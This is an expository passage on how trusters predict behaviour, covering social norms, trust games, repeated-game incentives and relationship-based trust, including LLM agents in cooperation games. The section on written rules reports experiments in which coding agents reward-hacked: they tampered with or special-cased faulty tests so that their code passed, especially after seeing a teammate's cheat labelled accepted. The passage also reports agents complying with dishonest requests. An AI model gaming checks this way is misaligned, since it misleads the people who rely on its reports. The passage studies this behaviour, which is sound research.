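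The same survey provides some evidence that people use norms to judge strangers. Respondents read descriptions of communities that ranged from ones with good norms to ones where antisocial behaviour was common and accepted. For every kind of trusting behaviour in the survey, average trust fell steadily as the norms got worse, in both poor and better-off communities. The survey didn't measure whether respondents' trust matched how people in such communities behave.

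Predictions of whether an agent will follow a rule also have to account for the cost of following it. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021) found that when following a rule is more expensive, threatening punishment while also telling people that others conform can have harmful effects. Further experiments suggested that at least some people saw the punishment as unjustified. A rule with both a penalty and a high reported rate of compliance is therefore not necessarily safer to rely on than a rule with only one of these.

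An agent's incentive to comply can also change after the two sides have agreed. In the simulation in *Trust and Normative Control in Multi-Agent Systems* (Urbano), suppliers sometimes receive a new offer while they still have a contract to complete. A low-integrity supplier then considers breaking an existing contract with probability 0.5, and a high-integrity supplier with probability 0.1. These numbers are assumptions rather than findings, but they show why a compliance rate measured when nobody had a better offer is a poor guide to what suppliers will do when they get one.

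### Do people treat trustworthiness as a norm?

The most useful norm for a truster would be a general rule that people should not betray those who rely on them. Researchers usually study it with the trust game. An investor can send money to a second player, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the second player decides how much, if any, to return.

Bicchieri, Xiao and Muldoon (2011), in *Trustworthiness is a social norm, but trusting is not*, tested whether people would punish an investor who refused to trust the other player, or a player who failed to reciprocate trust. Participants chose how much of a player's payoff to take away and predicted the most common choice among the other participants. Most expected most people to punish failure to reciprocate, but they generally expected no punishment for refusing to trust. It made no difference whether the other player was a stranger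 or a friend.

In *Drivers of trust and trustworthiness*, Reiersen (2018) used the same survey to study people who meet anonymously and only once. The participants again strongly believed that most people would punish untrustworthy behaviour.

These results help a truster who faces a stranger, because the norm applies to the trustee, who probably knows about it, while the truster breaks no norm by refusing. But people may be slightly less willing to deal with someone who has refused to trust. Macko and Malawski (2021), in *Is trusting a norm?*, confirmed that people won't fine an investor who refuses to trust, but suspected that they might avoid this investor in future. They asked participants to choose between a stranger and a partner whose behaviour in a trust game the participants had seen. In an experiment with 116 people, participants were more willing to choose the known partner if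 that person had trusted someone with money. In a second experiment with 270 people, only men who understood the game well preferred the stranger to someone who had refused to trust. This could easily be a chance result in one subgroup, so the evidence that people avoid those who refuse to trust is weak.

All of these studies measured normative expectations, but a truster also needs to know how many people return the money. In *Exploring the Generalization Process from Past Behavior to Predicting Future Behavior*, Harris, Lee and colleagues (2015) told 60 participants that an anonymous investor had entrusted each of them with $10, which had tripled to $30. Each participant could keep it all or return half, and 40 of them returned half. An investor who knew only this would expect to get back 2/3 × $15 = $10, just enough to break even.

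Harris and colleagues mainly wanted to know how investors choose between people. The employees had already played two other games. In one, they decided how much of their $10 fee to give to each of 60 charities, knowing that only one decision would count. In the other, they estimated short intervals of time. The researchers then showed employers these results, along with each employee's photograph and a few personal details. The first study had 30 employers and the second had another 30. For each employee, an employer decided whether to invest $10 in the trust game and whether to bet $10 on that person's estimate of the number of rocks in a jar.

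In the second study, employers also answered three questions about donations. On average, they said they would have given 16.1% themselves, thought people should give 12.6%, and expected the employees to give 10.7%. The employees gave 6.9% on average, so the employers overestimated the average donation by about half.

The researchers used each answer as a dividing line and checked how often employers invested in employees who had given more and refused those who had given less. They compared the results with the pattern they had found using the employees' actual donations. The line based on what people should give reproduced this pattern better than the other two did.

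For comparison, the researchers asked 317 people online to rate the employees on traits such as sincerity and competence. Dividing lines based on these ratings reproduced only part of the pattern, whichever traits the researchers chose. They concluded that estimates of normal behaviour predicted decisions in the trust game better than judgements of character did.

This comparison favours the norms because the norm estimates came from the employers whose decisions the researchers wanted to predict, while the character ratings were averages from other people. Harris and colleagues admit this is a fairly crude test of traits. They didn't test whether norm estimates predict decisions in games of skill, such as the one with the rocks.

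More importantly for someone deciding whether to trust, the study predicted whom employers would invest in, not who would return the money. Employees who gave more to charity were not significantly more likely to return half (correlation 0.19), though with only 60 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.4. Employers seem to have compared an employee's donations with a norm about charity, then used the result to predict behaviour that the norm doesn't cover.

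Judging character is not obviously a better way to predict behaviour than using social norms. Harris and colleagues report that the correlation between traits and behaviour is usually only about 0.3 across different situations, but higher when the situations are similar.

### Written rules for AI agents

Identifying the norm can be much easier when the trustee is an AI agent. Some developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and the company that runs an agent usually gives it further written instructions. A truster who can read these and knows which model the agent uses does not need to infer the rules from what other agents do. But to predict behaviour, the truster also needs to know which norms agents follow in practice, and under what conditions, and these documents only state how agents should behave.

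*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how often agents broke a written rule in different circumstances. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents received programming problems with tests they could run on their code. One test in each problem expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could obey the rule and fail, obey it and report the faulty test, or break it and pass.

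Vaid then varied what the agents could see of each other's work. In most of the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted, usually labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them may not mean much.

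| What the agent could see, besides the task and the rule | Agents that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
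| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |

The rule was the same in every row. Someone who knew the rule and knew that this model obeyed it 93% of the time when working alone would have greatly overestimated how often the model obeyed it in a team where somebody had got away with cheating.

Vaid relates these results to research on how people respond when they see others break a rule. The results also fit Bicchieri's distinction between empirical and normative expectations quite well. In people, a cheat in the shared record would create empirical expectations, because it shows what others do, and the "accepted" label would create normative expectations, because it shows what the group tolerates. This is only an analogy, since the experiments measured what the agents did and not whether they hold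 expectations as people do.

Another, less social explanation is that agents copied a teammate's cheat because it passed when all the honest solutions failed. This would explain why a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had nearly always rejected. But it can't explain the second row of the table, where agents had no cheat to copy and a single sentence about acceptance still raised cheating well above the usual level. Both explanations are probably partly right.

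The remedy depends on which explanation matters more. If agents treat acceptance as permission, accurate labels should restore most of the norm's effect. If they copy whatever works, someone has to remove the cheat from the record, a remedy Vaid did not test.

Other models responded differently to the same rule. A single accepted cheat raised the proportion of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. The effect was smaller for gpt-5.6-terra, which went from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it probably didn't obey only because it couldn't work out how to cheat. In this setting, the name of the model predicted cheating much better than the text of the rule did. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models, so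 the ranking may not hold for other kinds of work.

The evidence is less clear on how long the effect of a bad example lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose record had been empty from the start. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, nearly the same as for agents that started with an empty record.

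Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent that always cheated. The submissions had no labels, and each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Yet when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A truster worried about what an agent has seen may therefore do better to start a new session than to rely on an old one, although Vaid didn't test this as a remedy.

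These experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. An agent that obeyed the rule always failed the test. Agents have much less reason to cheat when honest work can pass, so a truster shouldn't expect 96% of agents to break rules in ordinary work just because a teammate has.

For tasks that do resemble these, a truster can turn the results into a rough forecast. In the experiment with live teams, 4% of agents cheated if their record contained only honest work, and 94% did if they had seen an accepted cheat. If q is the probability that the record contains an accepted cheat that the agent will see, the probability that the agent will follow the rule is (1 − q) × 0.96 + q × 0.06. This is 0.87 if q is 0.1, and 0.735 if q is 0.25. The truster can lower q by inspecting the record before the agent starts work.

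## Using an agent's incentives to predict its behaviour

Vaid's agents stood to gain by cheating, since honest work couldn't pass the tests. A truster who knows what a trustee gains from each of its options can try to predict its choice without having seen it act. This works only if the trustee understands its options and picks the one that benefits it most, and people and AI agents don't always do so.

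### From one order to many

In a simple trust game, a buyer decides whether to pay a new supplier in advance. If the buyer pays, the supplier can deliver and make a profit of 10, or keep the money without delivering and make 25. If the buyer doesn't pay, the supplier makes nothing. When the two will never deal again and nobody else will hear what happened, a supplier that cares only about money will keep the payment and not deliver. The buyer can foresee this and won't pay, so both miss a deal that would have suited them.

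The supplier's choice may change if the buyer plans to order every month and will stop for good after one failure to deliver. Let R be the supplier's profit each month if it delivers, T its profit in the month when it keeps the money, and P its monthly profit after that. Let δ be its discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that says how much it values a gain next month relative to the same gain today. Delivering every month is worth

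R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ),

and keeping the money now is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Delivering is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns this condition into R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With R = 10, T = 25 and P = 0, the threshold discount factor is 15/25 = 0.6. A supplier with this discount factor values delivering forever at 10/0.4 = 25, the same as stealing once.

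The discount factor depends on both the supplier's patience and the chance that the orders will stop anyway. If the supplier values next month's money at 0.95 of today's but sees only a 0.6 chance of another order, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and it will keep the money.

The truster rarely knows δ. A truster with no information about it might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which makes the probability of delivery one minus the threshold. The table shows how this probability depends on the supplier's other options, with R = 10 throughout.

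| Situation | T | P | Threshold for δ | Probability of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thieving supplier loses all its future business | 25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The same, but the buyer pays less of the price in advance | 15 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A thieving supplier can find a few new customers | 25 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A thieving supplier can start again under a new name at no cost | 25 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

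The bottom row is the case of whitewashing, where even the most patient supplier has no reason to deliver.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee delivery either, because the supplier must also expect the buyer to keep ordering. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove for a wide class of games that repetition can sustain an outcome everyone prefers, as long as another round is likely enough. They also note that everyone always defecting remains an equilibrium. A supplier that expects to lose the buyer even if it delivers may as well take the money and not deliver.

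A known end date removes the incentive to deliver. Suppose both sides know that the tenth order is the last. The supplier will keep the payment without delivering because it has no later orders to lose, so the buyer won't place the tenth order. The ninth order is then the last, and the supplier has no reason to deliver that one either. The same argument, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier order.

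The argument holds only if both sides know the end date. If only the supplier knows that it will close after the tenth order, it may deliver nine times and keep the money for the tenth. If nobody knows the date, cooperation can be rational throughout. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an error in its first version, which compared language models' cooperation with the prediction of constant defection even though nobody had told the models when the game would end.

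### Trust as a belief about interests

The political scientist Russell Hardin built a theory of trust on similar reasoning. He describes trust as "encapsulated interest" in a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. The truster thinks the trustee has reason to take the truster's interests seriously because it values their relationship and wants it to continue. The trustee's interests therefore include some of the truster's.

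Hardin's account of trust is narrower than defining trust as a probability. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could count on seeing him walk past at the same hour every day, but he didn't walk for their benefit, so by Hardin's definition they relied on him without trusting him. Henry Farrell's essay *Trust, Distrust, and Power* discusses the objection that trust in Hardin's sense is really just knowledge of other people or power over them. Farrell thinks this objection over-simplifies. A robber with a gun can be nearly certain that a cashier will hand over the money, but few people would say that the robber trusts the cashier.

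Knowing why a supplier delivers on time helps a truster predict what it will do when something unplanned happens. A fine for lateness and the hope of next year's orders can both make on-time delivery likely, but only the hope of future orders gives the supplier a reason to point out that the buyer has ordered the wrong part.

Hardin's theory also gives a truster little reason to rely on a newcomer who is only passing through town, because a trustee can only value continuing a relationship that it already has or expects to have.

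### Patience as a measure of trustworthiness

Hardin's account doesn't include a measure of how much a trustee values the future. Hazard and Singh (2011), in *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce*, argue that the discount factor can serve as one. Someone who is indifferent between $90 today and $100 tomorrow has a discount factor of 0.90 per day. Their intuition is that trustworthy agents are patient, which is why we expect a shop for local residents to sell better goods than a tourist trap.

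They make four assumptions:

1. An agent's trustworthiness changes slowly enough for recent measurements to be useful.
2. One agent's gains and losses are comparable with another's.
3. An agent's total utility is the sum of what it gains and loses from separate events.
4. An agent makes and keeps commitments only when doing so maximises its utility.

They then define trustworthiness as a single, fairly stable number that ranks agents by how much effort they would make to keep a promise. One agent is more trustworthy than another if, all else being equal, it would keep a harder promise. An agent that would keep a hard promise must also be willing to keep an easier one.

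They prove that any measure with these properties corresponds to the discount factor. In the proof, a trustee can accept a loss of utility now in return for a gain later. Because utilities add up, the trustee compares the two by summing them. Stability requires that a trustee who is indifferent between two plans today is also indifferent when both start a month later, so a delay can only multiply a plan's value by a fixed factor. An event worth u today is therefore worth xᵗ × u if it happens t periods from now, for some number x.

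A trustee with a higher discount factor, x, gives more weight to the later benefit and will give up more now to get it. Suppose keeping a promise means giving up 9 today for a benefit of 10 tomorrow. A trustee with x = 0.95 values the benefit at 9.5 and keeps the promise, while one with x = 0.85 values it at 8.5 and doesn't. Because trustworthiness has to be a single number, and x already affects which promises a trustee keeps, Hazard and Singh conclude that x is that number.

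Much of this conclusion follows from the proof's assumption that a trustee gets a payoff of exactly zero if it breaks its promise. Suppose instead that the trustee with x = 0.85 would feel guilt equivalent to losing 2. Leaving guilt aside, keeping the promise leaves it 9 − 8.5 = 0.5 worse off than breaking it. This is less than 2, so it keeps the promise. Two equally patient trustees can therefore behave differently if only one of them minds breaking its word. The theorem is best understood as a result about agents that differ in patience but in nothing else that affects whether they keep promises.

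### Inferring patience from what agents do

The paper also explains how a truster could estimate a trustee's discount factor, δ. In the first example, a seller advertises a high-quality item for $5. A good item costs the seller $4 and a poor one $1, so the seller can earn $1 honestly or $4 by cheating. A cheated buyer would warn three other customers who each buy one item per period, and the seller would lose $3 of profit in every later period. Cheating therefore gains $3 now and costs 3 × δ/(1 − δ) later, so it is more profitable than honesty only if δ is below 1/2.

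If the item turns out to be good, the buyer learns that δ is at least 1/2. A buyer who initially thought all values from 0 to 1 were equally likely then raises their expected value of δ from 1/2 to 3/4. If the item is poor, they lower it to 1/4 instead.

Other people's comments can narrow the range further. Hazard and Singh imagine a buyer who reads one comment implying that δ is at least 1/2 and another implying that it is at most 7/8, which gives an average of 11/16. The buyer wants a $10 item that costs the seller $7 to make well or $4 to make badly, and would warn one other customer if cheated. The buyer should expect a good item, because cheating would gain the seller $3 but lose it future profit worth 3 × 11/5 = $6.60. Hazard and Singh conclude that the seller would cheat, but they have reversed their own inequality.

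The truster needs the probability that δ is above the threshold for the particular deal, which can't be calculated from the average alone. If δ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/2 to 7/8, the supplier with a threshold of 0.6 will deliver with probability (0.875 − 0.6)/0.375, or about 0.73, compared with 0.40 without the comments.

A truster can also work out a seller's discount factor, δ, from its price cuts. Someone selling a used snowblower in Los Angeles might ask a high price at first and reduce it until somebody buys. Hazard and Singh calculate the best series of prices for one seller facing one impatient buyer, whose highest acceptable price is equally likely to be anything between zero and a known maximum. Each price is the previous one divided by 1 + √(1 − δ), so a seller with δ = 0.75 should cut the price by a third each period, and a seller with δ = 0.96 by only a sixth.

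A buyer's eagerness to trade provides similar evidence. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for an item and expects its price to fall from 80 to 70 to 62 in successive periods. If the buyer waits one period and buys at 70, they must have preferred a gain of 30 next period to an immediate gain of 20, so δ is above 20/30, or 0.67. But they didn't wait another period for a gain of 38, so δ is at most 30/38, or 0.79.

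Each of these calculations requires the truster to know something else about the trustee, such as its costs or the most it would pay. A company that buys tyres that last five years instead of paying 80% more for tyres that last ten may be impatient or just short of cash. The person selling the snowblower may be moving to a smaller home. Hazard and Singh suggest watching several price cuts to detect such changes, but they illustrate their methods with calculations and don't test them on real traders. Economists' estimates of people's discount rates also vary widely, partly because people don't apply one rate to every choice. Someone's patience when selling a snowblower may therefore be weak evidence of their patience in keeping promises.

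All these methods also depend on evidence of the trustee's behaviour, but they can use actions other than keeping or breaking promises. For example, the truster can learn from the prices a seller sets before it has completed any sales. If the truster has seen no actions at all, Hazard and Singh recommend treating all discount factors as equally likely, or starting from a more pessimistic distribution if bad agents often return under new names.

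One argument is that agents will seldom fake patience, because an impatient agent would have to give up money now for later gains that it doesn't value much. This is plausible for small rewards, but less convincing when a few weeks of setting prices as a patient agent would could earn it enough trust to commit one very large theft.

### When self-interest gives the wrong answer

Even a perfect estimate of the trustee's discount factor predicts only what the trustee will choose to do, not how well they will do it. Someone who repairs cars well and cooks badly may be equally patient in both jobs, so the truster needs separate evidence of skill at the task in question.

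A patient trustee may also cheat when it expects not to be caught. If buyers notice only half of all betrayals, the minimum discount factor at which the supplier stays honest rises from 0.6 to 0.75, because each theft has only a 50% chance of losing it future business. Hazard and Singh accept that a thief can have a high discount factor if it thinks punishment is unlikely.

Small errors about private payoffs matter too. If a buyer knows only that the supplier could gain between 15 and 40 by keeping the money, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.75.

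The most serious difficulty is that people often pass up money they could safely take. In a one-shot trust game, a selfish second player returns nothing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites a review of experiments in which people in this role returned about 37% of the tripled amount on average. At that rate, if an investor sends $10, the second player receives $30 and returns about $11.

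*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested this outside the laboratory. Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. They gave each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum or public office such as a police station, said they had found it on the street, and left without giving contact details. Each wallet was a transparent card case holding a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held local currency with the purchasing power of $13.45. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner within 100 days.

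Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The reporting rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and no country had a statistically significant decrease. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. They then asked 299 members of the public and 279 academic economists to predict the results for the United States.

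| Money in the wallet | Reported (US, UK and Poland) | Public's prediction (US) | Economists' prediction (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

People who reasoned from financial incentives got the direction wrong. Only 18% of the public and 29% of the economists correctly predicted that reporting would rise with the amount.

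Cohn and colleagues checked whether hidden incentives could explain the result. Security cameras, the presence of other people and differences between American states' lost-property laws did not meaningfully change the effect of money. The public didn't expect a larger reward for returning more money. Employees weren't keeping the cash and returning only the wallet, since the researchers recovered over 98% of the money in the wallets they collected.

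They think two motives explain the result. One is concern for the owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money and a key than one with the same money and no key, although the key was useless to them. The other is reluctance to see oneself as a thief. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but whether it held a key made no reliable difference.

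A truster could include these motives in the formula as a loss that reduces T. If keeping the money would make the supplier feel as bad as losing 10, T falls from 25 to 15 and the threshold from 0.6 to 0.33. But the formula can't predict behaviour if the truster chooses the size of this loss to fit whatever the trustee did. The truster has to estimate the loss from separate evidence, which Cohn and colleagues tried to provide with their surveys. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, so the norms of the trustee's community could be part of that evidence.

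The experiment is less informative about ordinary trade. The employees were at work, could identify the owner, and could do the right thing by sending one email. None of the wallets held thousands of dollars. The results show that a larger temptation doesn't always make people less honest, but not that it's safe for a buyer to prepay a stranger.

### Whose incentives matter for an AI agent

For an AI agent, the truster first has to decide whose gains and losses to put into the formula. The agent's operator, the company that developed its underlying model, and the model itself may all influence what the agent does, and their incentives can differ.

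The operator is usually the one who profits from an order, and its incentives matter particularly because models often do what their operators ask. Affonso cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which language-model agents complied with 79% to 98% of requests to be dishonest, while people complied with 42%.

A truster can estimate separately what the operator wants and whether the agent will obey. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the operator wants the order delivered. The agent carries out 95% of honest instructions and 90% of dishonest ones, and it delivers the order whenever it refuses a dishonest one. The probability of delivery is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. If the agent refused half of the dishonest instructions, the probability would be 0.86.

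The developer has almost no stake in any one order. It may want the model to have a good reputation among all its customers, but it also wants them to find the model useful, which can mean that the model bargains hard for them. The developer influences the agent mainly through training, long before the truster meets the agent.

The results of this training are difficult to predict from the developer's incentives. Affonso found that the developer's identity explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size or reasoning ability did, but models from the same developer changed greatly over time. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50% of choices for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for its GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Size also matters, since OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Affonso argues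 that nobody could have predicted these shifts from the companies' announcements, so anyone deciding whether to trust a model needs to know its version as well as its developer.

The goals that a model acts on come partly from training and partly from its instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, and the recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly always defected in games played once. Affonso's prompts gave only the rules, the previous moves and a request for a choice, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70% of the time. Affonso's games also lasted ten rounds, so the instruction may not explain all of the difference. Still, a truster who assumes that an agent is trying to maximise its operator's profit should have some evidence that it was instructed to do so.

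### Do language models respond to payoffs and time?

Tewolde and colleagues test the repeated-game condition fairly directly. In their trust game, the trustee gets 10 for sharing its returns with an investor, 20 for keeping them, and 4 if there is neither investment nor sharing. The threshold is therefore (20 − 10)/(20 − 4) = 0.625. The researchers matched six models with one another in this game and three others, either once or repeatedly with a 0.8 chance of another round. Theory predicts higher payoffs in the repeated games, and the average rose from 0.07 in single games to 0.59 in repeated ones, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

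When Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation barely changed. This doesn't show that the agents failed to consider the future, because cooperation can be rational in this game whenever that chance is above (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, and every value tested was. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a better test because it used a wider range of discount factors (0.1, 0.5 and 0.99), in a game where agents could help one another by giving up some of their own payoff. Most models cooperated more at higher values, especially those designed for reasoning.

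The results are harder to reconcile with theory when partners change every round and each player sees its new partner's past moves. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation here was higher when further rounds were less likely. Making the future more valuable to such an agent might therefore not improve its behaviour.

Affonso told the models in the prompts that the game would last ten rounds, so the experiments tested the effect of a known last round. The table shows how often three models cooperated at the beginning and end of the game.

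| Model | First round | Tenth and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% |

According to Affonso, people's cooperation in the last round typically settles between 10% and 20%. Strict backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round, and only GPT-5 Nano came close to that. But Gemini 3 Pro may have been at least as good at pursuing its own interests, because the fixed strategies it played against included tit-for-tat, and the best reply to tit-for-tat in this game is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up points by cooperating at the end, which could reflect a preference for fairness or a failure to reason about the last round. Affonso couldn't rule out either explanation, and ran only one trial of each pairing for the newest models.

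Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated about equally often overall, at 56% and 57%, but a buyer who used those averages to predict behaviour in the last round against Gemini 3 Pro would have been badly wrong. A buyer whose contract with such an agent is about to end should instead use the agent's behaviour in final rounds, if that data is available.

Models also respond to changes in the payoffs, but not very strongly. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models at different stages of training, with copies of a model playing one another for 200 rounds. In one game, players could keep a unit or contribute it to a shared pool. When the private cost of contributing a unit rose from 0.2 to 0.6, cooperation fell from 42% to 31% among fully trained models, but only from 60% to 57% among models trained only to predict text. The further training therefore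 seems to have made these models more sensitive to incentives and less cooperative.

In another of these games, each player could give up some of its own payoff to help two others. The fully trained models cooperated only 9% to 12% of the time at every payoff setting, even though the 99% chance of another round given in the prompt exceeded the highest threshold, about 0.91. The theory allows this, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. But a truster who saw that the condition was met and expected cooperation would have been wrong about nine times out of ten.

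Multiplying every payoff by the same number is an especially clean test, because the top and bottom of (T − R)/(T − P) change by the same factor and the threshold stays the same. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) varied the scale from 0.01 to 1,000 in 10,000 games, using five commercial models and five languages. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt.

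The scale of the payoffs also changed how the models responded to being told they were selfish or cooperative. When none of the payoffs was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt said they were selfish than if it said they were cooperative. For the Claude and Gemini models, this reversed at larger scales. Some of the language differences may come from the translations, since the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the models to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues also presented the game as a criminal interrogation, which may have affected how the models interpreted the numbers. But a truster who has correctly calculated an agent's incentives should still check whether it behaves the same way when the same amounts are given in another currency, such as yen instead of dollars.

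## Using known relationships between agents

A supplier's incentives depend partly on its ties to other agents. A parts maker that sells nearly all its output to one car company risks losing most of its sales if it upsets that customer, while one that belongs to the car company's main rival may gain from delivering late. A truster that knows about such ties can use them to set an initial level of trust in a trustee it has never dealt with, and to judge what others say about that trustee, since partners may overstate its reliability and rivals may understate it.

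### Inferring links in a marketplace

Agents seldom publish their relationships, so the truster often has to infer them. *Trust Evaluation Through Relationship Analysis* (Ashri, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2005) describes how an agent could do this when it has just entered an electronic marketplace and has no history with anyone there.

The method makes no assumptions about how other agents work internally. It starts from what each agent can see, called its viewable environment, and what it can change, called its region of influence. In a marketplace, these are the part of the market the agent can observe and the products it can sell there. The truster also considers what each agent wants to buy or sell, then compares agents in pairs and looks for four patterns. The examples in the table involve a memory chip maker and a desktop computer maker.

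| Link | Pattern | Example | Starting trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | One agent can see a market where the other sells | The computer builder can see the chip maker's offers | No formula |
| Dependency | One agent wants to buy what the other sells | The computer builder needs those chips | 1 − k × I |
| Competition | Both want to sell, or both want to buy, the same product | A second firm sells the same chips | No formula |
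| Collaboration | Each wants to buy something the other sells | The chip maker also buys its office computers from the builder | k × I |

"Collaboration" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Two firms that design a product together but buy nothing from each other would not count.

Ashri and colleagues stress that the truster can identify only possible links. They assume that sales stay private between buyer and seller, so the truster can't tell whether two firms that look like natural trading partners have ever dealt with each other. The truster also needs to know what agents sell and want, which rules the method out in some domains. For example, most agents in the ERC-8004 registry don't list a service.

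Some patterns involve more than two agents. Suppose the chip maker also starts to sell computers and competes with the builder for a school's order. The builder now depends on its own competitor for parts. Ashri and colleagues note that this puts the chip maker in a privileged position, which a truster should take into account. If the school is the truster, it might reasonably worry that the chip maker will deliver the builder's chips late.

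### From a link to a starting value

Once the truster has found a link, it estimates the link's intensity, I, on a scale from 0 to 1. Intensity depends on facts such as how many other sellers there are, how scarce the product is and how much the two agents trade. These facts can reverse a dependency. A computer builder may depend on its chip maker, but if many firms sell the same chips and hardly anyone wants them, the chip maker depends on the builder. Ashri and colleagues leave the exact calculation to whoever applies the method.

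If only the truster depends on the trustee, its trust starts at 1 − k × I, where k is a constant between 0 and 1. If they depend on each other, it starts at k × I. With k = 0.9 and I = 0.8, trust is 0.28 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. The reasoning is that a buyer with nowhere else to go is easy to exploit, but a buyer that also supplies the seller can retaliate. Ashri and colleagues add that unequal mutual dependence should earn less trust, because the weaker side can't retaliate effectively.

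Ashri and colleagues give competitors no starting trust value. They think competition plainly doesn't favour trust, but that the truster should look at a competitor's links to other agents before deciding.

The two formulas are inconsistent. When a link has almost no intensity, the first gives trust close to 1 and the second gives trust close to 0, though in both cases the agents hardly matter to each other. Collaboration also consists of two dependencies, so a truster that collaborates with the trustee depends on it too, and both formulas apply. With the numbers above, the truster would have to choose between 0.28 and 0.72 for the same partner. Ashri and colleagues suggest two ways to settle such conflicts, fuzzy logic and learning from past cases, but don't develop either.

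Dependence gives the trustee an opportunity to cheat, but not necessarily a reason to. For example, a household with only one water company depends on it almost completely, yet the company nearly always supplies water. To predict what the company will do, the household would need to know the company's incentives and the rules it operates under, as well as the lack of alternatives.

The starting value also has little lasting influence. In the simplest version of the model, trust from direct experience is the average result of past dealings, so the first completed deal replaces the starting value entirely. Ashri and colleagues propose a framework and report no experiment, so 0.28 is not a measured chance that a supplier will perform.

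### Judging an agent by its associates

A truster can also reason from the record of agents linked to the trustee. Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET* is a reputation model that takes account of agents' social ties. Ashri and colleagues, including Sabater, describe how it treats an unknown seller. If the unknown seller has a strong collaborative link with a seller that usually offers good quality, the model assigns the unknown seller high trust for quality too. The rules use fuzzy sets, so a link can be strong to some degree rather than just strong or weak. Sabater calls the result neighbourhood reputation, and Ashri and colleagues call the reasoning behind it prejudice.

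Whether this prejudice is accurate depends on why the two agents are linked. Two hotels with the same owner may follow the same cleaning rules and answer to the same inspector, so a good record at one is useful evidence about the other. But firms can trade just because each needs what the other sells, so a careful printing firm and a careless courier can be each other's best customers. Even a shared owner is weak evidence if the work is different, since a company can run an excellent bakery and a terrible delivery service.

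The truster also needs a map of who is linked to whom. Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, points out that without one, ReGreT's social components can't work and the truster has only its direct experience to rely on.

Huynh's model, FIRE, requires less information. The rules that an agent's owner writes about roles can also cover relationships, such as having the same owner or being a registered customer. In one of Huynh's examples, an agent expects complete honesty from a team-mate and gives this belief full weight.

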